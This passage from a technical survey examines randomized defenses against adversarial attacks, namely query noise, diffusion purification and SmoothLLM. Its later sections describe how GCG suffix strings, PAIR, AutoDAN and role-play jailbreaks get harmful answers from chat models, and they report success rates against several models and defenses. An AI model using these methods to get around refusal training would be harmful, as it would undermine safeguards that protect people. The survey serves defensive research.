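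Lucas and colleagues also attacked frozen and random versions with projected gradient descent. For smoothing, the two versions were equally robust when each prediction used about five or more noisy copies. Results were also nearly identical for a defense that adds noise and then cleans the image with an energy-based model. The robustness of a defense based on diffusion models fell from 88% to 67% with a single frozen noise pattern, but three alternating patterns restored it to 88%. They conclude that the robustness of all three defenses comes mainly from their deterministic parts. They recommend avoiding randomness against attackers with full access, partly because deterministic defenses are easier to test.

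### Attackers who see only scores

Many attackers don't have access to the network, so they can't compute its gradients. They can only send images to an online service and see its answers, and the service may charge for queries or limit how many they can send. In slides on the work above, Gao acknowledges that stochastic defenses still make these attacks harder.

Suppose the service returns scores, and let f(x) be the score of the true label minus the highest other score. The attacker wants to lower f. To estimate its gradient, the attacker picks a random Gaussian direction u, takes a small step of size μ along it, and calculates

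(f(x + μu) − f(x))/μ · u

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation ν to every query. The attacker now compares f(x + μu + νv₁) with f(x + νv₂), where v₁ and v₂ are different noise draws. If f is roughly linear at this scale, the attacker's own step changes the difference by a typical amount of μ‖∇f‖ and the noise changes it by √2 ν‖∇f‖. The attacker then gets the direction of change wrong with probability

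arctan(√2 ν/μ)/π

This probability is 9% when the noise is a fifth of the attacker's step size, 30% when they are equal, and 49%, close to chance, when the noise is 20 times as large. Noise too small to change many labels can therefore hide an even smaller step.

The upper bound on the number of queries in the paper's theorem also depends on this ratio. It is proportional to (ν/μ + √2/2)², so it is almost six times as high for ν = μ as without noise, and about 230 times as high for ν = 10μ. However, this is a bound on how many queries suffice, so a higher bound doesn't prove that the attacker needs more. The case for the defense therefore depends on the experiments.

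The attacker can respond with a larger step. On CIFAR-10, the NES attack, which estimates gradients in this way, almost never failed when both ν and μ were 0.01. But very large steps give poor gradient estimates. On ImageNet, raising μ from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the failure rate of NES from 5.1% to 22.8%.

An attacker can also repeat each query M times and average the scores. This divides the noise by √M but leaves fewer steps within a fixed number of queries. With 10,000 queries and ν = 0.02, averaging ten repeats cut the failure rate of the Square attack, a random search, from 30.1% to 12.1% on CIFAR-10. NES's failure rate fell only from 48.4% to 44.3% on CIFAR-10 and rose slightly on ImageNet, from 76.2% to 78.1%. With ten times as many queries, it fell to 34.2% on CIFAR-10 and 69.1% on ImageNet.

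Qin and colleagues argue that averaging repeated queries gives the attacker only limited help, because one term in their bound remains even when the number of repeats, M, is infinite. That term probably reflects a loose proof. With unlimited repeats, an attacker would learn the exact average score at every point and could compare points without interference from the noise, so the defender's protection comes from the limit on queries.

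NES also used a step of only 0.001 in those averaging tests, a twentieth of the noise, which favors the defense. For the next comparison, Qin and colleagues tuned the step size and the number of repeats in the attacker's favor. The table shows the share of attacks on CIFAR-10 that failed within the query limit, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05.

| Defense | Clean accuracy | NES | Bandit | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
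| None | 96.6% | 1% | 3% | 2% |
| Noise on queries, ν = 0.02 | 93.6% | 5% | 48% | 12% |
| Noise in fine-tuning only | 91.7% | 41% | 12% | 6% |
| Noise in fine-tuning and on queries, ν = 0.05 | 92.4% | 52% | 84% | 38% |
| Adversarial training | 89.5% | 81% | 62% | 50% |
| Adversarial training and noise on queries, ν = 0.05 | 87.4% | 84% | 89% | 73% |

Against NES, noise on the queries alone raised the failure rate by only four points, though successful attacks needed 843 queries on average instead of 466. Most of the protection against NES came from the trained weights. Against Square and against Bandit, which estimates gradients as NES does, fresh noise made a large difference even on top of adversarial training. Fine-tuning on noisy images also let the defender use larger noise without losing much accuracy.

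This is a real benefit for a service that can limit queries, and it resembles the game in which each attack carries a penalty for the attacker. It also reverses the usual advice to vote over many noisy copies. Qin and colleagues point out that such a vote may help an attacker who estimates gradients, because the defender's own averaging removes the noise.

*Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) moves the noise to the network's hidden features. It links the protection to the variance of the noise and the network's behavior near the input. In tests on CIFAR-10, averaging five or ten repeats of each query weakened the defense even when the attacker had no extra queries, but feature noise still protected better than the alternatives. Feature noise also lowered accuracy on clean inputs.

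The title of *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) indicates that recent work still tries to disrupt the attacker's estimates. The random scaling of class scores described earlier has the same aim, but an attacker who sees only labels wouldn't notice it.

None of these query defenses slows a transfer attack, in which the attacker prepares the perturbation on another network and submits it once. Qin and colleagues do not study transfer attacks, and the 2023 paper on feature noise leaves them to future work.

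## Diffusion purification: separating real robustness from random obstruction

Random resizing fails because one perturbation can fool the network at nearly every size and position. Diffusion purification adds noise to the image and then reconstructs it with a generative model, which changes the image much more than resizing does. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced this defense as DiffPure.

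A diffusion model normally starts from pure noise and uses a neural network to estimate and remove it step by step. DiffPure uses only the last part of this process:

1. Mix the input x with Gaussian noise ξ to get √a·x + √(1 − a)·ξ, where a is slightly below 1.
2. Estimate the noise in the result, subtract a small part of it and add a little fresh noise. Repeat until the noise is gone.
3. Pass the purified image to an ordinary classifier.

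For CIFAR-10, a is about 0.90 and the second step runs 100 times. On a pixel scale of 0 to 1, the initial noise has a standard deviation of about 0.16, or 41 brightness steps. Neither network has to train on adversarial examples, so the defense can protect an existing classifier and isn't designed for one kind of attack.

### Washing out the perturbation

According to Nie and colleagues, the initial noise washes out the perturbation, and the denoising then recovers a clean image. They prove that the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the distributions of clean and adversarial images keeps falling as the noise increases.

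The theorem doesn't quantify how far the divergence has fallen when denoising starts, but for a single image we can use the total variation formula for Gaussian pre-processing. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74, more than ten times the standard deviation of the initial noise. At that length, the total variation distance between the distributions of the noisy clean and attacked images is nearly 1, so the initial noise provides no guarantee against such an attack.

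A second theorem gives an upper bound on the distance between the purified image and the clean one. The bound is the length of the perturbation plus two terms that grow with the amount of noise, which is why Nie and colleagues recommend using little noise. Since the bound is never smaller than the length of the perturbation, the theorem can't show that purification brings the image closer to the clean one.

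In the first results, DiffPure was 70.6% accurate under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, compared with 65.2% for the best adversarially trained network of the same architecture that used no extra data. On ImageNet with a budget of 4/255, the figures were 40.9% and 37.9%.

Nie and colleagues already suspected that randomness contributed to these results. When they made the denoising deterministic, adding no fresh noise, accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack fell to 39.9%, although accuracy on clean images rose slightly. A different sampler that did add fresh noise reached only 38.5%, so fresh noise alone wasn't enough.

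### Why the first figures were too high

Attacking DiffPure requires the gradient through all the denoising steps, but storing every intermediate result takes too much memory. The original evaluation used the adjoint method, which avoids storing them by solving a second differential equation, but its accuracy depends on the numerical solver. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) instead calculated gradients for a process that removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps.

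Under PGD, averaging over 20 noise draws, DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 74.4% with adjoint gradients and 46.8% with the new gradients. AutoAttack was weaker than PGD here, with accuracy at 63.6% under the new gradients. On ImageNet, accuracy under PGD was 38.7%. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) later found an error in AutoAttack's version for randomized defenses that made purification look more robust than it was. (They are not the group that designed Random Self-Ensemble.) For a larger CIFAR-10 classifier, *ADBM* (2024) reports 45.8% accuracy, compared with 71.3% in the original DiffPure paper and 51.1% in Lee and Kim's evaluation.

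Lee and Kim also tested a variant that guides the denoising to keep the output similar to the input. Guidance raised clean accuracy from 87.7% to 93.8% but lowered accuracy under attack from 38.4% to 6.9%, presumably because it preserves the perturbation along with the image. Purification even lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained classifier under attack from 69.0% to 58.2%, whereas Nie and colleagues had reported that combining the two helps.

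### Fixing the random numbers

These attackers knew the networks but not the noise that the defender would draw. Liu and Wei measured how much robustness remains when the attacker knows the noise too, and split the result into two parts:

accuracy under attack = accuracy with known noise + residual

To measure the first part, they calculate the random seed from the image's position in the data set and the denoising step number. The same image then always gets the same noise, while the attacker prepares the perturbation and in the final test.

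The tests used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and 200 ImageNet images. Each attack took 40 steps, and the averaged attacks used 15 noise draws per step. On CIFAR-10, the attacker had full gradients through the purifier. Full gradients took too long to compute on ImageNet, so the attacker used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which calculates the gradient as if the purifier returned its input unchanged.

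| Accuracy | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 86.0% | 67.2% |
| Noise unknown, one draw per step | 71.9% | 63.7% |
| Noise unknown, average over 15 draws | 59.3% | 59.0% |
| Noise known | 23.7% | 29.5% |
| Residual under the averaged attack | 35.6 points | 29.5 points |

The known-noise result for ImageNet is probably too high. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that the assumption behind BPDA is reasonable for blurring and JPEG compression but not for diffusion models, which change even clean images considerably.

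Liu and Wei attribute the residual to the attacker's failure to find the best direction. Perturbations made for two different noise draws had an average correlation of 0.08. Averaging over draws raised the correlation with the best attack on the actual draw to 0.17. They liken an averaged attack to a transfer attack because the attacker optimizes against the average purifier but faces a single draw.

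They use a geometric model to explain why this correlation matters. Among perturbations of a given length, those that fool the classifier form a cap around the most harmful direction, so a perturbation works only if it points close enough to that direction. To test the model, they gradually turned random perturbations toward the adversarial direction for the classifier without the purifier. For most images, accuracy fell sharply over a narrow range of angles, as the model predicts. With the purifier in place, attacks that correlated more strongly with the known-noise attack also left a smaller residual.

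### Purified images are farther from the clean ones

Liu and Wei found that purification moves attacked images farther from the clean originals instead of restoring them. The average ℓ2 distance to the clean image rose from 1.08 to 3.64 on CIFAR-10 and from 3.5 to 17.7 on ImageNet. Images with small random noise in place of an attack ended up equally far away, so most of the distance comes from the purifier's own noise. Purification also lowered structural similarity, a measure of how alike two images look, from 0.965 to 0.796.

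As a group, the purified images became more similar to clean images, which fits the first theorem by Nie and colleagues. But this similarity doesn't predict robustness. In a version without the initial noise, increasing the denoising steps from 20 to 150 made the purified images statistically less similar to clean ones, while accuracy with known noise rose from 3.5% to 43.0%.

Liu and Wei found a better predictor in compression. With the noise fixed, all the images in a small neighborhood move in nearly the same direction and end up closer together, although far from where they started. For a purifier f with fixed noise, the compression rate is

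‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ / ‖δ‖

averaged over small random changes δ. A rate of 0.231 means that a change of 8 brightness steps reaches the classifier as a change of about 1.8 steps. To predict accuracy under attack, the authors measured how often the classifier withstands an attack of this reduced size on purified clean images.

| Version of the purifier, CIFAR-10 | Compression rate | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy, noise known |
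|---|---|---|---|
| Initial and fresh noise | 0.231 | 26.0% | 23.7% |
| Fresh noise only | 0.195 | 40.9% | 34.9% |
| Initial noise only | 0.281 | 10.6% | 10.9% |

The second row contradicts the washing-out explanation, because leaving out the initial noise raised accuracy by 11 points. The third row suggests that fresh noise helps even when the attacker knows it. This may be because a sampler that adds fresh noise has to remove more noise at each step to compensate. In the differential equations behind these samplers, it moves twice as far as a deterministic sampler along the score, the direction in which images become more probable most quickly. This could also explain part of the advantage over deterministic denoising that Nie and colleagues attributed to randomness.

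Following the score shrinks perturbations most in the directions where the data vary least. If the data are Gaussian with variance v in some direction, a step of size h along the score multiplies a perturbation in that direction by 1 − h/v. With h = 0.001, a perturbation keeps 90% of its length after 100 steps if v = 1, but less than 0.01% if v = 0.01. Natural images vary a lot in a few directions and very little in most others, so denoising removes most of a random perturbation but preserves changes that resemble real differences between images.

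Two of the three predictions may be too high because the compression rate averages over random directions, whereas an attacker can concentrate on the directions that the purifier compresses least. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* supports the general picture, finding that purification rarely restores the response to the clean image and more often smooths perturbations into a consistent direction.

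### Crediting the randomness itself

Liu and colleagues independently proposed the same test with known noise. They also tried revealing only the initial noise or only the fresh noise to the attacker, using a purifier very similar to the one Liu and Wei tested on CIFAR-10. The attack took 20 steps and averaged over 10 draws of whatever noise remained unknown.

| Noise known to the attacker | Accuracy, ℓ∞ 8/255 |
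|---|---|
| None | 47.3% |
| Initial noise | 45.4% |
| Fresh noise | 35.3% |
| Both | 16.8% |

Revealing the initial noise reduced robustness by only two points, which suggests that this noise was not the main protection. When the denoising was deterministic, however, revealing it removed almost all the robustness, because no randomness was left.

Both studies find that most of the measured robustness disappears when the attacker knows all the noise, and that purification does little to restore the clean image. Liu and Wei count only the accuracy with known noise as genuine robustness, and recommend purifiers that compress more. But Liu and colleagues argue that unknown noise does protect the classifier, and propose increasing the randomness as well as improving the purifier.

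To support this, they gave the attacker a list of 128 noise draws and had it take one step along the gradient averaged over them. This raised the loss much less than a step aimed at one known draw. They conclude that no single direction works against all the draws. The experiment doesn't prove this, because a single averaged step can miss a perturbation that works against many draws, just as averaged attacks missed the weaknesses of Boosted Adversarial Training.

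They also fine-tuned the diffusion model on adversarial perturbations reshaped to resemble Gaussian noise. Accuracy with unknown noise rose from 47.3% to 51.5%. Accuracy with known noise improved too, so training can strengthen the part of the defense that doesn't depend on keeping the noise secret.

### Is known noise the right test?

Adversarial risk, as defined for a randomized classifier, assumes that the attacker commits to x′ before the defender draws the noise. The test with known noise reverses this order. For a single image, the two error rates are

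Noise unknown: sup over x′ of E[ 1{f(x′, ξ) ≠ y} ]

Noise known: E[ sup over x′ of 1{f(x′, ξ) ≠ y} ]

where f now includes the classifier, ξ stands for all the noise, and the averages are over ξ. The second is at least as large, because the attacker can choose a different x′ for each draw. The difference is the matching penny gap, with noise draws in place of the members of a mixture.

The residual therefore combines the matching penny gap, which protects the classifier as long as the draw stays secret, with the attacker's failure to find the best x′ against the average, which is only obstruction. Revealing the noise removes both, so the test can't separate them. The low correlations between attacks on different draws don't separate them either, because even an attacker with unlimited computing power can't aim at the best direction for an unknown draw.

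Stronger attacks show that obstruction accounts for a large part of the residual. Liu and colleagues used 200 steps and 20 draws per step, without knowing the noise, and reduced their purifier's accuracy from 47.3% to 41.0%. Liu and Wei measured 59.3% for a very similar purifier. The 18-point difference between 59.3% and 41.0% is about half of Liu and Wei's residual.

Small steps may have weakened Liu and Wei's averaged attack. Each step was a thirtieth of the budget, so steps in conflicting directions could cancel before the perturbation reached its full size. The resulting perturbations had an average ℓ2 length of 1.19. The budget allows up to 1.74, and uniform random noise within that budget has a length of 1.00.

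Part of the residual may be real protection. Lee and Kim combined the answers from several purification runs, which removes most of the mismatch between the average purifier and a single draw. With 40 runs and twice the usual number of noising steps, clean accuracy rose by 8 points and accuracy under attack stayed about the same. If the mismatch were the main obstacle for the attacker, accuracy under attack should have fallen. But the attacker estimated each gradient from only 20 draws, so it could still have missed a better perturbation because its gradients were noisy.

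Liu and colleagues note that an attacker who learns the seed or the initial state of the random number generator could work out the noise. A defender can prevent this by using a secure generator and drawing new noise for every query. For such a defender, the test with known noise overestimates adversarial risk, though it does measure how a purifier with frozen noise would perform.

If the attack with known noise found nearly all the errors, the two kinds of test together place the true accuracy of this CIFAR-10 purifier under attack between about 17% and 41%. Even 41% is far below the 63.4% that Lee and Kim list for an adversarially trained network of the same architecture under AutoAttack.

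Researchers still use evaluations with unknown noise. *NADD* (2026), a purification defense that amplifies the noise, averages gradients over 20 draws in its evaluation. Narrowing the range would take more draws and more steps, and Liu and colleagues already needed about a week on eight graphics processors to run the attack with 200 steps and 20 draws on 1,024 images of ImageNet size.

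## Random edits to prompts: SmoothLLM and its assumptions

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a harmful answer anyway, and attackers can produce one by adding a string of characters to a harmful request. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an attack from 2023, uses the model's gradients to search for such attack strings, which usually look like gibberish. Unlike the small perturbations in image attacks, these strings can make up much of the prompt. In one set of GCG prompts, they averaged 96 of 168 characters.

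Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, proposed a defense against these strings that works with any language model and needs no retraining:

1. Make N copies of the prompt, usually no more than 20.
2. Change a random share q of the characters in each copy, for example 10%.
3. Run the language model on every copy.
4. Have a judge, such as a list of typical refusal phrases or a second model, mark each answer as harmful or harmless.
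5. Return a random answer from the majority. A tie counts as harmless.

The edits can replace scattered characters (swaps), replace a continuous run of characters (patches) or insert new ones. They can fall anywhere in the prompt, because the defender doesn't know whether it contains an attack string or where. If most of the answers to the edited copies are harmful, SmoothLLM returns a harmful one.

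### Fragile attack strings

Robey and colleagues explain the benefit by the fragility of the attack strings. The search fits a string to the model by swapping tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model reads. Changing a few random characters usually disables the string. Without edits, GCG strings succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama2, two open models of that period. Changing 10% of the string's characters cut this to below 1% for some kinds of edit. (The text of the paper attributes this result to insertions and patches, a figure caption to swaps.)

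SmoothLLM requires the model's harmful answer to be unstable, so that the model refuses when it is given randomly edited copies of the prompt. Gaussian smoothing of images instead requires a base classifier that keeps its answer under noise.

In the 2023 experiments, SmoothLLM with swaps and more than six copies reduced GCG's success rate to below 1% on both models. With only two copies and an edit rate of 10%, it fell from 98% to 13.9% on Vicuna. A tie counts as harmless, so with two copies the attack has to succeed on both edited copies. For some of the headline results, the researchers tried many combinations of copy number and edit rate and reported the best one.

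They also compared SmoothLLM, set to ten copies and an edit rate of 5%, with two deterministic defenses. One removes words that aren't in a dictionary. The other, a perplexity filter, rejects text to which a language model assigns a very low probability. The comparison included PAIR, an attack that uses one language model to write readable, persuasive prompts for the target model. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

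| Attack | Defense | Vicuna | Llama2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | None | 58% | 2% | 34% | 1% |
| GCG | Dictionary | 10% | 0% | 4% | 1% |
| GCG | Perplexity filter | 1% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| GCG | SmoothLLM | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| PAIR | None | 82% | 4% | 76% | 50% |
| PAIR | Dictionary | 82% | 4% | 76% | 50% |
| PAIR | Perplexity filter | 81% | 4% | 15% | 43% |
| PAIR | SmoothLLM | 47% | 1% | 12% | 25% |

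The perplexity filter, which uses no randomness, did as well as SmoothLLM against GCG, so random edits are not the only way to exploit the oddness of GCG's strings. SmoothLLM did do better than the filter against PAIR, but the fragility of gibberish can't explain its advantage there.

The edits also make harmless prompts harder to understand. With 20 copies and patches covering 5% of the prompt, Llama2's accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, dropped by 6.4 points to 70.3%, and Vicuna's dropped by 5.5 points to 71.9%. At an edit rate of 20%, the model sometimes replied that the question made no sense, and the judge misclassified this reply as a jailbreak because it contained no refusal phrase.

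Robey and colleagues report that a variant of SmoothLLM avoids the loss on harmless prompts. It answers the unedited prompt if at least one edited copy gets a harmless answer. As described, this would give the attacker the harmful answer whenever the edits disabled the attack in even one copy. But they report low attack success for the variant, so the description is probably wrong.

### A guarantee for k-unstable strings

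The guarantee requires the attack string to be k-unstable, which means that the jailbreak fails if at least k characters of the string change and works if fewer do. Let α be the probability that a single edited copy gets a harmless answer. Under this assumption, α is the probability that the random edits change at least k characters of the string. The defender edits each copy independently, so the number of harmless answers follows a binomial distribution, and SmoothLLM resists the attack with probability

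Σ C(N, t) αᵗ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over all t from N/2 (rounded up) to N

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. If each of 11 copies escapes the attack with probability 0.7, a majority escapes with probability 0.92. If each escapes with probability 0.4, a majority escapes with probability only 0.25, and adding copies makes this worse. (As with random resizing, an attacker who can resend the prompt benefits from the fresh edits.)

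The edit rate therefore has to be high enough to bring α above one half. For example, a prompt might have 168 characters, 96 of them in the attack string, with k = 8. At an edit rate of 10%, swaps affect 16 characters, about nine of them in the string. This gives α ≈ 0.80, and ten copies resist the attack with about 99% probability. At 5%, swaps affect only eight characters, all of which would have to fall in the string to break the attack, so α is about 0.01 and the guarantee is practically zero.

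These figures use the standard formula for drawing without replacement. The formula in the SmoothLLM paper counts the ways to choose i of the edited characters where it should count the ways to choose i characters of the attack string. Used as written, that formula would give an α below 0.00002 in the first example.

### Strings that sometimes survive

In *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) tested the k-unstable assumption on Llama2 and Vicuna and found that it rarely holds. As more characters change, the success of GCG and PAIR declines gradually instead of dropping to zero at some k. They call the original guarantee too conservative, but if an attack sometimes still works after k changes, it is too optimistic about those cases.

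They replace the assumption with a weaker one, called (k, ε)-unstable: after at least k changes, the jailbreak still works with probability at most ε. The lower bound on α is then 1 − ε times the probability that the edits hit at least k characters of the string. For GCG strings on Llama2 with swaps, they fitted the success rate after k changes as

0.292 e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

To bring this below ε = 0.05, k must be at least 6. With a 240-character prompt, a 100-character string and a 10% edit rate, α is at least about 0.93, and ten copies resist with a probability above 99.9%.

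This calculation requires the 5% to hold for each string separately, but the fitted curve is an average over many prompts. If every string survives 5% of its edits, the vote stops nearly all attacks. If 5% of the strings survive every edit and the rest survive none, the average is the same, but the vote fails on 5% of the prompts. The constant 0.013 in the fit could come from such strings. The new guarantee also assumes that the attacker doesn't adapt to the defense, and the tests covered only models with seven billion parameters.

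### What carries over from images

Gaussian noise doesn't carry over to text because a character can't be changed slightly. The continuity account has a counterpart for text, but it doesn't protect against long attack strings. If swaps affect 16 characters per copy, two prompts of equal length that differ in more than 32 positions can't produce the same edited copy. An attacked prompt and the same request followed by 96 harmless characters will nearly always differ in more than 32 positions, so the total variation distance between the distributions of their edited copies is 1 and there is no guarantee.

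Smoothing can certify a prompt against a few changes without assuming anything about the attack. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, hide random tokens of the prompt. The system's own instructions stay visible. Suppose the user's text has n tokens, each copy shows a random m of them, and the attacker has replaced r. A copy shows none of the replaced tokens with probability

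P = C(n − r, m) / C(n, m)

Such copies are the same with and without the attack, so the attack can change any label's share of the vote by at most 1 − P. If a share p of the copies leads to a refusal, the refusal is certain to keep its majority as long as p − (1 − P) is above one half.

With 20 of 100 tokens visible and 99% of the vote, this condition certifies two replaced tokens. Cheng and colleagues print a weaker condition, which for two labels amounts to p + P > 1. That condition can't be right, because it would certify 18 replaced tokens even though almost 99% of the copies would then show at least one token the attacker chose. Under the correct condition, protection against 20 replaced tokens out of 100 requires copies that show at most three tokens each, even if the vote is unanimous.

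Language models have trouble with such fragments, so Cheng and colleagues fine-tune the model on prompts with hidden tokens, just as the base classifier in randomized smoothing is trained on noisy images. They report that the success rate of gradient-based attacks on Llama-3 fell from 84.2% to 1.2%. Performance on harmless prompts was 94.1%, compared with 74.3% for character edits. These measurements don't depend on the certificate. *CluCERT* (2025) also certifies language models by smoothing, but it first filters the input and computes the radius for the filtered text.

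The smoothing account therefore applies best to SmoothLLM. GCG strings resemble the small regions of error around an image, because most of their neighbors don't work as attacks, so a vote over the neighbors defeats them. The mixed-strategy account adds little, since a vote over many copies approximates a deterministic rule. Obstruction may also play a part. Robey and colleagues point out that GCG needs gradients and that SmoothLLM, with its random edits and vote, isn't differentiable.

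### Requests in ordinary language

An attacker can also disguise a harmful request as a role-play or a hypothetical scenario. A language model, like a person, can read text with some wrong letters, so the request keeps its meaning when 10% of the characters change. Such a prompt has no separate attack string to disable, and no realistic number of edits makes the jailbreak fail. The guarantee doesn't cover these prompts because they don't meet its condition. The token certificate is valid for them but of little use, since a long role-play differs from a plain request by far more than a few tokens.

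*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) replaces the character edits with rewrites meant to preserve the prompt's meaning. A language model produces the copies by correcting the spelling, changing the tense, using synonyms, translating, summarizing, paraphrasing or reformatting the prompt. A small trained network selects among these rewrites for each prompt. The vote works as in SmoothLLM, but the method has no certificate.

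The table shows results on Vicuna for prompts made against the undefended model. AutoDAN is an attack that refines handwritten jailbreaks. The last column gives the share of requirements in harmless instructions that the model met.

| Defense | GCG success | PAIR success | AutoDAN success | Harmless instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 46.8% |
| SmoothLLM with swaps | 0% | 46% | 56% | 18.7% |
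| One paraphrase, no vote | 20% | 36% | 50% | 29.8% |
| Vote over paraphrases | 12% | 40% | 52% | 40.7% |
| Vote over summaries | 4% | 28% | 28% | 29.1% |
| Vote over chosen rewrites | 2% | 20% | 26% | 44.2% |

Voting over paraphrases was no better against PAIR and AutoDAN than a single paraphrase, although a different model wrote the single one. The kind of rewrite mattered more. A faithful paraphrase keeps the prompt's fictional setting, but Ji and colleagues suggest that a summary can drop the setting that misled the model, leaving a plain request that the model refuses.

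Paraphrasing also showed that GCG strings carry some meaning. Vicuna often turned them into readable instructions about tone, role or output format, and 83 of 100 paraphrases fit known categories of human-readable jailbreak. Character edits may therefore work by making these hidden instructions unreadable to the model.

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested such defenses on six open models with fluent jailbreak prompts, mostly from public sources. They tested SmoothLLM, a vote over rewrites, and a method that hides 30% of the words in each copy, has the model fill them in, and takes a vote. The table gives the share of prompts that succeeded.

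| Model | No defense | SmoothLLM | Hide and fill in | Vote over rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 24% | 38% | 36% | 32% |
| Granite 4.1 | 56% | 49% | 28% | 62.5% |
| Four other models | 0% | 0% to 4% | 0% | 0% to 1.5% |
| Average of all six | 13.3% | 15.2% | 10.7% | 16.0% |

The choice of model made a much larger difference than the choice of defense. Pratap and colleagues suspect that random characters weaken Phi-4's refusals, which the model learned on clean text. The increase from 24% to 38% has a p-value of about 0.03, but it is one of 30 comparisons and the p-value is not corrected for that, so it could be chance. Granite's drop from 56% to 28% is too large to be chance, so hiding words does sometimes break up a fluent jailbreak. When it doesn't, the model probably restores the request by filling in the missing words.

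These attackers didn't know which defense they faced. Cheng and colleagues write that defenses without a proof often fail against attackers who adapt to them.
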